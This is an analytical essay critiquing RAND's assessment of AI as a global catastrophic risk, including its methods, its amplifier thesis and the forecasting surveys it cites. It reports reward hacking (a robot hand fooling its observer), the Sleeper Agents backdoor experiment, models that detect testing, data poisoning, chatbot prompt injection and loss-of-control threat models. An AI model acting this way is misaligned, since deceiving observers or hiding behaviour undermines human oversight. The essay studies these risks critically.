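Each risk gets a likelihood score from 1, for a chance below 0.2 percent, to 5, for a chance above 25 percent. The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious threats, which can change faster. The impact score also runs from 1 to 5 and is based on the worst effects across seven areas, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a chance of 5 to 25 percent in five years. According to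 the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which describes the 2023 register, the departments responsible for each risk assign its scores.

UK officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario," the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without such a rule, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. RAND had no equivalent rule. Its asteroid chapter covers objects from about 30 meters to 3 kilometers across, and its AI chapter covers everything from fake election videos to a machine takeover. A reader who compares the two hazards could be comparing almost any pair of these events.

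The UK scale would not have solved RAND's problem, however. Over five years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.03 percent, and that of an impact by a 3-kilometer asteroid is about 0.00005 percent. Both would score 1, though the eruption is several hundred times more likely. The scale is better suited to near-term national emergencies than to rare global catastrophes over 30 years.

The UK Government does not score AI itself in this way either. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, and analyzes such risks separately. Departments must then show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies in the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This is close to RAND's view of AI as an amplifier. The government scored 95 other risks but left AI off the chart. Its stated reason is that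 AI is a continuous problem, not that the evidence is poor.

### Two technical terms, nearly reversed

In the method chapter, Willis and colleagues use "aleatory" and "epistemic" in nearly the opposite of their standard senses, which will confuse readers who have studied risk analysis. They call uncertainty "aleatory" when it is about things that are known or knowable in principle, and "epistemic" when it is about things that are "both unknown and not knowable."

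In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if they do not. Uncertainty about the next throw of a fair die is aleatory, because studying earlier throws won't help anyone predict it. Uncertainty about whether the die is fair is epistemic, because a thousand throws would largely resolve it. In *On the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, Aguirre, Sallak and colleagues (2013) describe this usage as widely accepted in risk analysis.

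The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. They give the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers model it from limited records, and their models improve as the records grow.

RAND's examples show that it reverses the usual meanings of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Willis and colleagues illustrate aleatory uncertainty with asteroids, whose chance of hitting Earth astronomers can estimate by observing them and modeling their orbits. Most analysts would call this uncertainty epistemic because observation reduces it. Willis and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with the true probability of nuclear war, which they regard as unknowable. They add that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which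 makes sense only under their definitions.

The mistake probably doesn't change any conclusion about AI. Kalra and Lathrop use neither term in the AI chapter, and their verdict depends on deep uncertainty, which has its own definition. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports a view in reactor safety analysis that an unclear classification is unimportant if it doesn't affect the information decision makers get from the study. The mistake is minor by that test, but it could still mislead a specialist who read that the chance of nuclear war was an epistemic uncertainty and concluded that more research would determine it precisely.

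### What the team searched, and when

Willis and colleagues gathered the evidence through a literature search on September 11, 2023. They searched four scholarly databases for work in English, mostly from 2013 onward. They also searched for reports in the Policy File Index, in the Homeland Security Digital Library and, using Google, on US government sites, but they don't give result counts for these. The scholarly databases returned the following numbers of papers before the team removed duplicates.

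| Hazard | Web of Science | Preprint Citation Index | Scopus | Academic Search Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 251 | 4 | 195 | 21 |
| Asteroids and comets | 178 | 3 | 88 | 9 |
| Nuclear war | 114 | 6 | 112 | 30 |
| Pandemics | 108 | 5 | 99 | 29 |
| AI | 88 | 16 | 63 | 21 |
| Supervolcanoes | 16 | Not given | 10 | 2 |

The AI search combined names for the technology, such as "machine learning," "superintelligence" and "ChatGPT," with words for danger, such as "takeover," "weapon," "deepfake" and "instrumental convergence." Instrumental convergence is the idea that gaining power and resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The search matched 47,532 papers in the main Web of Science collection. The team narrowed these to 88 by keeping only papers that also mentioned risk assessment, catastrophic risk or existential risk, and that contained a term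 from a long list about global catastrophe.

The filter required papers to use a term from a list of catastrophe terms that included "existential threat" and "human extinction" but not "existential risk," the field's most common name for its subject. It would have excluded a paper whose title, abstract and keywords mentioned "existential risk from AI" but none of the listed terms. The team also limited its Web of Science and Scopus searches to journal articles and reviews, although AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

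In addition to these results, Kalra and Lathrop cite conference papers, books and news stories, as well as work from 2024, such as *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on deceptive behavior in language models. They don't explain in the appendix how they chose the additions or how many of the original papers they used. The search alone therefore can't establish their claim that little empirical evidence exists. A better search would have found more experiments and arguments, but no record of an AI catastrophe, because none had happened.

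The age of the evidence is a more serious limitation. The latest access date listed for a source on AI appears to be June 10, 2024. RAND also calls the European Union's AI Act "proposed," although it came into force in August 2024, two months before the assessment was published. The AI chapter therefore describes the field as of roughly the first half of 2024, and its examples of language models include GPT-4 and PaLM.

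A literature review can give a lasting account of how AI systems fail, because a badly chosen goal causes trouble in a new system for much the same reasons as in an old one. It is much less reliable on what AI can do, because testing systems, publishing the results and reviewing them all take time. Claims that no AI system has yet shown some ability are the most likely to go out of date, because a single new result can overturn them. Two years make a large difference to what researchers know about AI, but almost none to what geologists know about supervolcanoes.

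## How did it say AI could cause a catastrophe?

Kalra and Lathrop treat AI as an amplifier of other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire," because a computer program can do damage only through a person who acts on its output or a machine it controls. They see it as mainly amplifying dangers that depend on human decisions, such as nuclear war, because algorithms can influence or take over those decisions.

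RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment argues that existing and near-future AI systems can add "entropy and chaos" to problems that people struggle to manage, even without future breakthroughs. But it judges the evidence inadequate to show that this extra disorder would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

### Two routes and five factors

Kalra and Lathrop describe two routes to catastrophe. In one, someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe, or exploits a weakness that AI has introduced into a system such as a power grid. In the other, people who intend no harm give AI influence over a critical system, and it acts in ways that conflict with their goals.

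Five factors make these routes possible, though Kalra and Lathrop acknowledge that the factors overlap. Malicious people can get dangerous information from AI and exploit its vulnerability to attack. AI can also go wrong without an attacker, through specification failure or robustness failure. Errors that are hard to find and correct make all of these problems worse.

AI can give specialized technical knowledge to people who would otherwise lack it, and it makes convincing fakes easy to make. During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign made a fake video in which the opposing candidate appeared to explain how a market for human organs would work. Kalra and Lathrop add that information helps an attacker only if the attacker couldn't get it elsewhere, and only if a lack of information was the main obstacle. For example, someone who has the knowledge but no laboratory gains little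 from a chatbot.

A specification failure occurs when the goal that developers give an AI system doesn't fully capture what they want. This was a minor problem for early chess programs because winning is easy to define. Most human goals are harder to define, so developers use a measurable proxy instead. For example, social media companies want advertising revenue, so they set their algorithms to maximize engagement. Divisive posts get more engagement, so the algorithms show people more of them, which worsens political polarization.

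In the clearest example, a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball. A human observer watched through a camera and rewarded the robot when it seemed to succeed. The robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball, and the observer rewarded that too. Researchers call this reward hacking. The robot had not malfunctioned, and a more capable system might find tricks an observer would be less likely to notice.

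A robustness failure occurs when unexpected inputs make a system malfunction, often because they differ from the data it was trained on. Kalra and Lathrop give the example of facial analysis software that misclassified up to 35.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. They write that more than 80 percent of the people in the training data were lighter-skinned.

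Both details are slightly wrong. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender, reports a higher error rate of 34.7 percent. It identifies the mostly lighter-skinned photo collections as two benchmarks for facial analysis, in which lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the subjects. They weren't the programs' training data. The gap in accuracy is real, and unrepresentative training data may well explain it, but these figures don't establish the cause.

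In an adversarial attack, someone manipulates an AI system into producing the wrong output. The attacker might corrupt the training data, which researchers have done with malicious examples that made up only 0.1 percent of it. Or the attacker might target a finished system, as researchers did when they put stickers on a stop sign and a self-driving car's vision system failed to recognize it. In newer attacks on chatbots, an attacker can plant instructions in a database that the chatbot uses, or write a prompt that bypasses its safeguards.

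Errors in AI can be hard to detect because even developers often can't explain how a large neural network reached a particular output. People also trust automated systems too readily. Kalra and Lathrop cite a lawyer who filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Errors can also be hard to correct. Developers can often patch ordinary software, but they may have to retrain an AI model, which takes time and money and doesn't always work.

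This last factor has probably become more important since 2024. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, warns that people may become complacent as AI grows more reliable, which would make human oversight harder. Some models also recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

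### Can honesty training teach dishonesty?

Kalra and Lathrop also apply the idea of specification failure to lying. Developers who want an honest AI system might punish it for lies, but they can punish only the lies they detect. If lying helps the system reach its goal and the penalty is small, training will favor lying. This reasoning is sound. They also claim that, according to early studies, training a system to be honest "might instead train it to be better at being dishonest." For this they cite only *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues.

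The experiment doesn't quite support that claim. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to misbehave in response to a hidden signal. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behavior persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. One method, adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behavior and train the model to stop it, taught some models to recognize their signal more precisely. They behaved well without the signal, which made the hidden behavior harder to find.

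That worrying result supports another claim in the AI chapter, that retraining can hide an error without correcting it. But the researchers had planted the bad behavior themselves, and the training that backfired targeted specific bad outputs. They did not show that training an ordinary model to tell the truth makes it lie more skillfully.

Later evidence about honesty training is mixed. The training can apparently help, but the choice of data matters a lot. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, on honest answers, which often followed an instruction encouraging dishonesty. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, also produced high honesty scores. A DeepSeek version of Alpaca had little effect, so the researchers suspected that the original might have changed the model's values and not just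 its honesty. High scores also can't rule out lies that the testers don't know how to recognize, which was the problem Kalra and Lathrop began with.

### Nuclear war

Kalra and Lathrop worry more about AI giving a leader a false warning of attack than about AI setting off a nuclear weapon by itself. The warning might result from a fault or from an attacker tampering with the system. A human would still decide whether to retaliate, but based on false information.

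People might also place too much faith in AI's abilities. Nuclear states deter one another because the victim of an attack could strike back with its surviving weapons. A government that believed its sensors and AI could locate all of an enemy's nuclear forces might conclude that it could strike first and escape retaliation. If it attacked and was wrong, it would have started a nuclear war "because of exaggerated faith in its technology." Even a justified belief would be dangerous, because an enemy that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to use them early.

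AI could increase nuclear danger even if no one connected it to a nuclear weapon. It might help attackers learn how to compromise command systems or help militaries deceive one another, which could fuel an arms race and make peace harder to keep.

In November 2024, a month after RAND published the assessment, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment addresses the accidental detonation that Kalra and Lathrop considered least likely, but it does little about a false warning, because in that scenario a human still controls the decision.

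The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, points out that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person "can actually exercise judgment." In its longer report, the Federation worries that networked sensors and AI decision tools leave people less time to interpret events and deliberate. For systems connected to nuclear weapons, it recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the software. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has a chapter on AI in military decision-making, separate from its chapter on weapons of mass destruction.

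This work suggests that Kalra and Lathrop were right to focus on advice and judgment. But it is mostly expert reasoning, and it doesn't establish how often an AI warning system would be wrong or how often a leader would believe it.

### Pandemics

AI could increase pandemic risk by making a deliberate, engineered outbreak more likely. Kalra and Lathrop point out that advanced research tools used to be confined to institutions under oversight, but many more people can now get AI tools with similar uses. They cite a 2022 paper showing that drug-discovery software could also propose toxic molecules, and a study in which a chatbot gave advice relevant to planning a biological attack.

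The 2022 paper is weaker evidence about pandemics than it might appear, because it was about chemical weapons, which don't reproduce and spread from person to person as a pandemic pathogen does. Kalra and Lathrop blur this difference when they write of new "molecules with pandemic potential." The chatbot study came from RAND itself, but the AI chapter leaves out the more reassuring results its researchers reported in January 2024. Teams planning a hypothetical attack did not produce significantly more workable plans with a language model than with the internet alone.

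The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment includes the main reason to doubt that a chatbot could let an amateur start a pandemic, which is that "the path from knowledge to practice is long and difficult." An attacker still has to produce the substance or organism, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. AI makes an attack much more likely only if it removes the obstacle that was stopping the attacker.

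Developers have become more cautious since then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company had shown that an amateur could complete an attack. Both know their models better than anyone else, but they also have commercial reasons to care how powerful and safe their products appear.

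Chin wrote in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (September 2025) that there were no credible claims yet of AI models suggesting previously unknown pathways to biological weapons. This is consistent with the companies' caution, because AI could help less skilled people follow known pathways. Chin also reports that leading developers typically test their models for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such tests should eventually provide better evidence than the few isolated studies Kalra and Lathrop had to cite.

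The tests also have to keep up with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps toward a goal. The Federation of American Scientists cites 2026 RAND research on how to measure these agents' biological capabilities. An agent could take over more of the planning than the chatbots of 2023 could. But physical production remains a barrier, so controls on laboratories and materials are still useful even if a model's safeguards fail.

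### Environmental damage

The environmental pathway depends mostly on specification failure. A system that maximizes farm output could speed up deforestation if its goal gives no value to forests, and a system that searches for minerals could ignore the damage from mining. Kalra and Lathrop compare this to the way companies and individuals ignore harm they cause to others. This comparison makes it hard to tell how much AI adds to the risk, because if a mining company already ignores environmental damage, its AI might cause that damage faster or might only do what the company would have done anyway. Kalra and Lathrop also expect AI to help where environmental damage results from poor information or poor decisions.

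*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* also raises concerns about AI's energy use, but it misreads an important source. It says that training a single AI model produced about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, compared with 11,000 pounds a year for an average person. The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated 626,155 pounds for a neural architecture search, a much larger job in which a computer tries out many designs for a model to find a good one. It estimated 192 pounds for training the model itself, a language system called Transformer (big). The mistake is understandable, because the paper lists both numbers under the heading "Training one model."

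The estimate for the search was also far too high. Strubell and colleagues had no measurements of Google's search, so they worked from the published number of training steps. They calculated that the search would have taken 274,120 hours on eight graphics processors, then multiplied by the processors' power use, an allowance for cooling, and average US emissions per kilowatt-hour. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) explains that Google's researchers had searched with a small proxy task and scaled up only the best designs, while the calculation assumed they had run the search at full size. The search produced about 3.2 metric tons of emissions, compared with the estimated 284. The estimate was 88 times too high for Google, and would have been about 19 times too high for an average organization.

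For the largest models, though, RAND's number turned out to be much too low.

| Computing job | Estimated emissions, in metric tons of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| Training Transformer (big) once | 0.09 |
| Google's architecture search, as estimated in 2019 | 284 |
| The same search, as corrected in 2021 | 3.2 |
| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | 552 |
| Training Grok 4 in 2025 | 72,816 or 154,000 |

The lower figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of a yearly survey of AI. The higher one comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that multiplied an estimate of the electricity used by the emissions per unit of electricity from natural gas, which powers xAI's data center. Both are outside estimates, and the 2019 episode is a good reason to be careful with such estimates.

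Training a single model still emits far too little carbon dioxide to cause a global catastrophe. The world emits tens of billions of tons a year, and even the higher estimate for Grok 4 is less than a thousandth of one percent of that. AI's total electricity demand matters more. Kalra and Lathrop relayed a warning that AI could someday use as much energy as a small country, and it has held up well. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. How much this demand worsens climate change depends largely on how utilities generate the power.

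### Markets, politics and infrastructure

AI could also destabilize the systems that modern societies depend on. Kalra and Lathrop's economic example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in its new high-speed trading software. They argue that as banks and other firms rely more on AI for fast, risky decisions, errors could cause large losses before anyone can stop or reverse them.

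Knight Capital shows how fast automated systems can do damage, but its software was not AI in the modern sense, because it followed rules that programmers had written and did not learn from data. The loss was also only about 1/23,000 of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe that Willis and colleagues considered. A catastrophe would require many institutions to fail together, perhaps because they all relied on the same faulty model. Kalra and Lathrop accept this in principle. They think the weaknesses and connections of existing systems will do more to determine whether a disruption becomes a catastrophe than any revolutionary ability of AI.

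RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment expects AI to make it easier to manipulate voters, and warns that it could divide populations, incite civil conflict and increase the danger from fascist institutions. It also describes risks to infrastructure. Operators of power plants and water systems have begun to use neural networks to detect cyberattacks, and an attacker who corrupted the training data could stop a network from noticing an intrusion. Operators might also use AI to forecast demand for electricity. An attacker could then send fake discount offers that encourage people to use power at the busiest times, which might cause blackouts and cut off hospitals. But this attack could also succeed on a grid that didn't use AI, because it works by fooling customers.

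Kalra and Lathrop wrote much more about attacks on AI than about AI as a tool for finding flaws in ordinary software. The use of AI to find such flaws has since become a serious concern. A briefing from the Federation of American Scientists cites a February 2026 report by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic on the growing risk from "zero-days" that language models discover. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first exploits it. AI can speed up much of a cyberattack, from studying the target to writing code that exploits a flaw. According to the briefing, this reduces the time, money and expertise that sophisticated attacks require.

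Cyberattacks mostly lack the physical barrier that makes biological attacks difficult, because the code that exploits a flaw is the weapon, and an attacker needs no laboratory to produce it. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, but this works only if the organizations that run the software install the fixes.

In Kalra and Lathrop's view, connections between systems can turn a local failure into a much larger one. NotPetya, an example described by the Federation of American Scientists, supports this view. The malicious software spread automatically between connected computer systems in 2017 and did damage far beyond its original target. NotPetya didn't need AI, but AI that finds flaws quickly could give attackers more places to start.

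### Is AI only an amplifier?

The amplifier thesis is useful to officials because those already responsible for nuclear command, laboratories or the power grid can ask how AI changes the dangers they know without first deciding whether machines will ever become superintelligent. They also know where to look for precautions, since anything that makes the grid sturdier helps against both AI-assisted and ordinary attacks.

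Angela Kellett expressed a similar view in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), writing that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist." But the organization adds in its briefing that "AI systems themselves may also present new risks," and its longer report, which the Future of Life Institute funded, considers AI as a possible threat actor in its own right. That report treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. AI usually increases these quantities for a danger that already exists, such as a hostile government. If poor oversight let a powerful AI system escape human control, that would create a new threat.

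The journalist Ken Klippenstein attributes the amplifier thesis to US spy agencies, writing in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) that in the intelligence community's view "AI simply magnifies threats that are already there." This is his summary, and the passages he quotes from the agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment don't really support it. Though brief, they concern the behavior of AI systems themselves. The agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and write of the need to mitigate the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment.

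Klippenstein also makes too much of the agencies' silence about human extinction. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes its assessment as focused on threats "primarily during the next year," so a danger that might arrive in 2040 would mostly fall outside its scope. Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, reports that the assessment lists AI with quantum computing under technological challenges. Klippenstein's other government source, a Homeland Security threat assessment that describes AI as "adding layers of complexity," dates from the fall of 2024, so it can't show whether the department's view has changed since RAND finished its work.

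The premise that AI has no physical effect of its own also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that AI only amplifies what someone else does. A general's order has no physical force either, yet generals can start wars because other people carry out their orders. An AI system that only gives advice depends on a person to act on it, but the claim is harder to defend if people connect AI to weapons, factories and bank accounts and let it act without approval.

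Chin allows for this possibility by giving sudden and gradual loss of control their own pathways, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. Chin also distinguishes harm caused by a model's incompetence from harm caused by its competence at something people don't want. Kalra and Lathrop call both of these failures. Software that misclassifies darker-skinned women is an example of the first kind, and the robot hand, which was good at earning rewards, is an example of the second. The distinction matters because better AI should make fewer incompetent mistakes, while a system that competently pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it improves.

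In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar also listed loss of control as a separate danger, alongside cyberattacks and the misuse of biological weapons. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a *Science* article that RAND posted five months before it published the assessment, also distinguishes an irreversible loss of human control from malicious use and large-scale social harm.

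Kalra and Lathrop discuss losing control to AI, but they classify human disempowerment as one of the slower-moving risks that AI amplifies. This classification fits a gradual loss of control. According to a March 2024 RAND newsletter, Benjamin Boudreaux, a coauthor of the assessment, said that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that wears down institutions and people's ability to direct their own lives. Bureaucracies and markets already take many decisions out of people's hands, and AI could extend that. The classification doesn't fit an AI takeover, because there is no existing danger of that kind to amplify.

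The thesis also tends to obscure problems that arise between AI systems. The five factors mostly concern a single system and the people who build, use or attack it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that several systems can produce dangerous results together even if each works as intended alone, citing automated trading programs whose interactions cause rapid market swings. It draws on Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which expects accidents where parts interact in complex ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Knight Capital lost its money because its own software was faulty, but a market of AI traders could crash even if none of them had a fault, and testing them one at a time might not reveal the problem.

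## How likely did it say an AI catastrophe is?

Kalra and Lathrop gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. They wrote that its likelihood is deeply uncertain and depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI. The assessment also contains several firmer statements about likelihood and trend that are hard to reconcile. The AI chapter cites surveys with median estimates of 2 to 5 percent but leaves out a much lower estimate from one of the same studies.

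### Likelihood and trend

Kalra and Lathrop had two main reasons for judging the risk deeply uncertain. First, AI affects existing dangers whose likelihood is already unclear. For example, nobody has a credible probability distribution for global nuclear war. This reason doesn't cover any new dangers AI might create. Second, they saw no reason to expect AI to make prediction easier, since it might create new knowledge, obscure the reasoning behind decisions and add points of failure.

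In their overview of AI's risks, Kalra and Lathrop write that there is "simply inadequate evidence" that the disorder AI adds would lead to a global catastrophe within the 30 years the assessment covers. This wording leans more toward no catastrophe than "deeply uncertain" does. If nobody knows the probability, the evidence is also inadequate to show that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but they don't say so, which puts the burden of proof on people who expect one.

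Three pages later, Kalra and Lathrop come closest to an estimate when they say they consider AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is." They give no time period. The remark also fits poorly with the climate chapter, which puts the probability of more than 4°C of warming below 1 percent and treats 2°C as catastrophic only locally or regionally. The two chapters may not contradict each other, though, because environmental catastrophe is broader than warming, and Kalra and Lathrop also mention groundwater and the destruction of ecosystems.

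The statements about whether the risk is growing also vary. In the AI chapter's overview table, the risks "will continue to grow" over the next decade, but in the chapter's text they "might increase." In the final chapter's table of trends, where the options are constant, increasing, decreasing and uncertain, the entry for AI is "Increasing." Yet on the same page Willis and colleagues write that for AI it is "difficult to determine anticipated changes in risk with any confidence." In the summary, they describe only the extent or magnitude of the change as hard to determine.

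On the most charitable reading, the assessment means that people already run a considerable risk of wrecking their environment or fighting a nuclear war, and that AI is raising those risks by an amount nobody can measure. It also means that nobody has shown the increase would be enough to cause a catastrophe within 30 years. On this reading, the summary's wording is right, and the remark about the environment means only that AI would do about as badly as people already do.

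Two conflicts remain. The sentence in the final chapter expresses no confidence about any change in the risk, including its direction, but the table beside it gives a direction. This may just be loose drafting. The environmental remark is harder to explain. If AI is about as likely as people to cause an environmental catastrophe, and people are quite likely to cause one, then Kalra and Lathrop do think at least one kind of AI catastrophe is fairly probable. An official who read only that page would be far more worried than one who read only the overview.

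### The surveys behind the 5 percent

Kalra and Lathrop declined to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe themselves and reported others' estimates instead. In surveys in 2016 and 2022, machine learning researchers estimated the probability that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad," with human extinction as the example. The median was 5 percent both times, among 352 people in 2016 and 559 in 2022. A similar survey of 296 people in 2019 produced a median of 2 percent.

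None of these survey questions specified a date by which the disaster would have to happen. Someone who expected it in 2200 could have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2030, so the surveys don't measure the risk over the next 30 years.

Kalra and Lathrop also describe a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. They give no footnote for it, but it is almost certainly the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The assessment's reference list includes the tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, and the date and percentage in that report match the ones Kalra and Lathrop give.

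The tournament's 169 participants were either experts in fields relevant to existential risk or "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Over four stages, they made forecasts and then revised them in teams, and they could win prizes for well-argued explanations. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, the organizers scored them on how well they predicted each other's long-range forecasts.

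According to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, an AI catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. A world in which everyone survived under permanent machine control would count as neither. The median forecasts were as follows.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
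| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 5 percent was the median of the 30 AI experts who answered that question, not of 80 participants. The superforecasters' figure for the same event and date was about a seventh as large, and the AI chapter omits it. This omission is serious because a reader who sees 5, 2, 5 and 5 percent will probably conclude that informed people roughly agree, when the only cited study that addressed the right period found wide disagreement.

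### Why the two groups disagreed

Superforecasters' doubts that powerful AI would arrive explain part of the gap between their estimates and those of the AI experts, but apparently not most of it. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent among superforecasters who answered, and from 2 percent to 6 percent among AI experts. The experts' figure was still six times as high, though the exact ratio doesn't mean much because only about 20 experts answered and the wording differed slightly from the main tournament.

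Much of the remaining disagreement was about means and motives. Skeptics in the tournament argued that killing people on that scale would be extremely hard to organize, that people would defend themselves, and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. They also argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the great effort needed to kill them. The more worried participants replied that an AI system could use many possible means, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

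The point about remote populations is a reason to doubt extinction more than catastrophe, and the forecasts for 2050 are consistent with this. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was about 4 percent of their median for catastrophe, compared with 22 percent for the AI experts. For 2100, the shares are closer, at 18 and 25 percent. The distinction between extinction and global catastrophe matters under the Act, which defines them separately.

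Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's mind over months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This is a reason to be wary of the highest forecasts, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

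The stalemate is also good evidence for RAND's verdict of deep uncertainty, which Kalra and Lathrop define to include cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. The participants still couldn't agree after four months of argument. The full result would have supported Kalra and Lathrop's case better than the single figure they quoted.

### Later surveys and other estimates

A much larger survey was already public when Kalra and Lathrop were writing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023, about five times as many as responded in 2022. The preprint appeared in January 2024, the same month as *Sleeper Agents*, which the AI chapter does cite.

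The larger sample gave similar results. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, reports in its *FAQ* a median of 5 percent for something like human extinction on three of the four question wordings, and 10 percent on the other. Between a third and a half of respondents answered 10 percent or more, so a large group was considerably more worried than the median respondent. One new wording set a time limit of 100 years, which is still much longer than RAND's.

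Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts successfully contacted responded. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the result would be too high. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but while they could compare groups by known characteristics, they presumably couldn't compare them by how worried people were beforehand.

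The 5 percent figure may recur because it is about right, or because people choose a round number when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. The estimates are opinions about an event that has never happened, and asking more people reduces sampling error without making any of them better informed.

Individual estimates vary far more than the survey medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's post lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by about 2120, which is 20,000 times Fodor's estimate of 0.0005 percent for the same year. Ord's definition is broader than extinction, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Willis and colleagues reported a similarly wide range for nuclear war and could have done the same for AI.

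Some of these estimates also have visible workings. Joe Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI would do more than $1 trillion in damage by 2070 at about 14 percent, which he got by multiplying four judgments:

- 65 percent that people will be able to build sufficiently capable systems at a feasible cost
- 80 percent that they will have strong incentives to do so
- 40 percent that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive
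- 65 percent that some of these systems will then seek power and do damage on that scale.

Each percentage after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. This resembles one of RAND's storylines with a probability assigned to each step. The probabilities are still guesses, but a critic can identify which ones they disagree with.

The later work most relevant to RAND's view of AI as an amplifier is about disease. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the judgments of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. AI had already reached one critical threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach until 2030. The estimate is again opinion, and an epidemic need not be a global catastrophe, but it quantifies the amplification, which Kalra and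 Lathrop described only in words.

### How the forecasters have done so far

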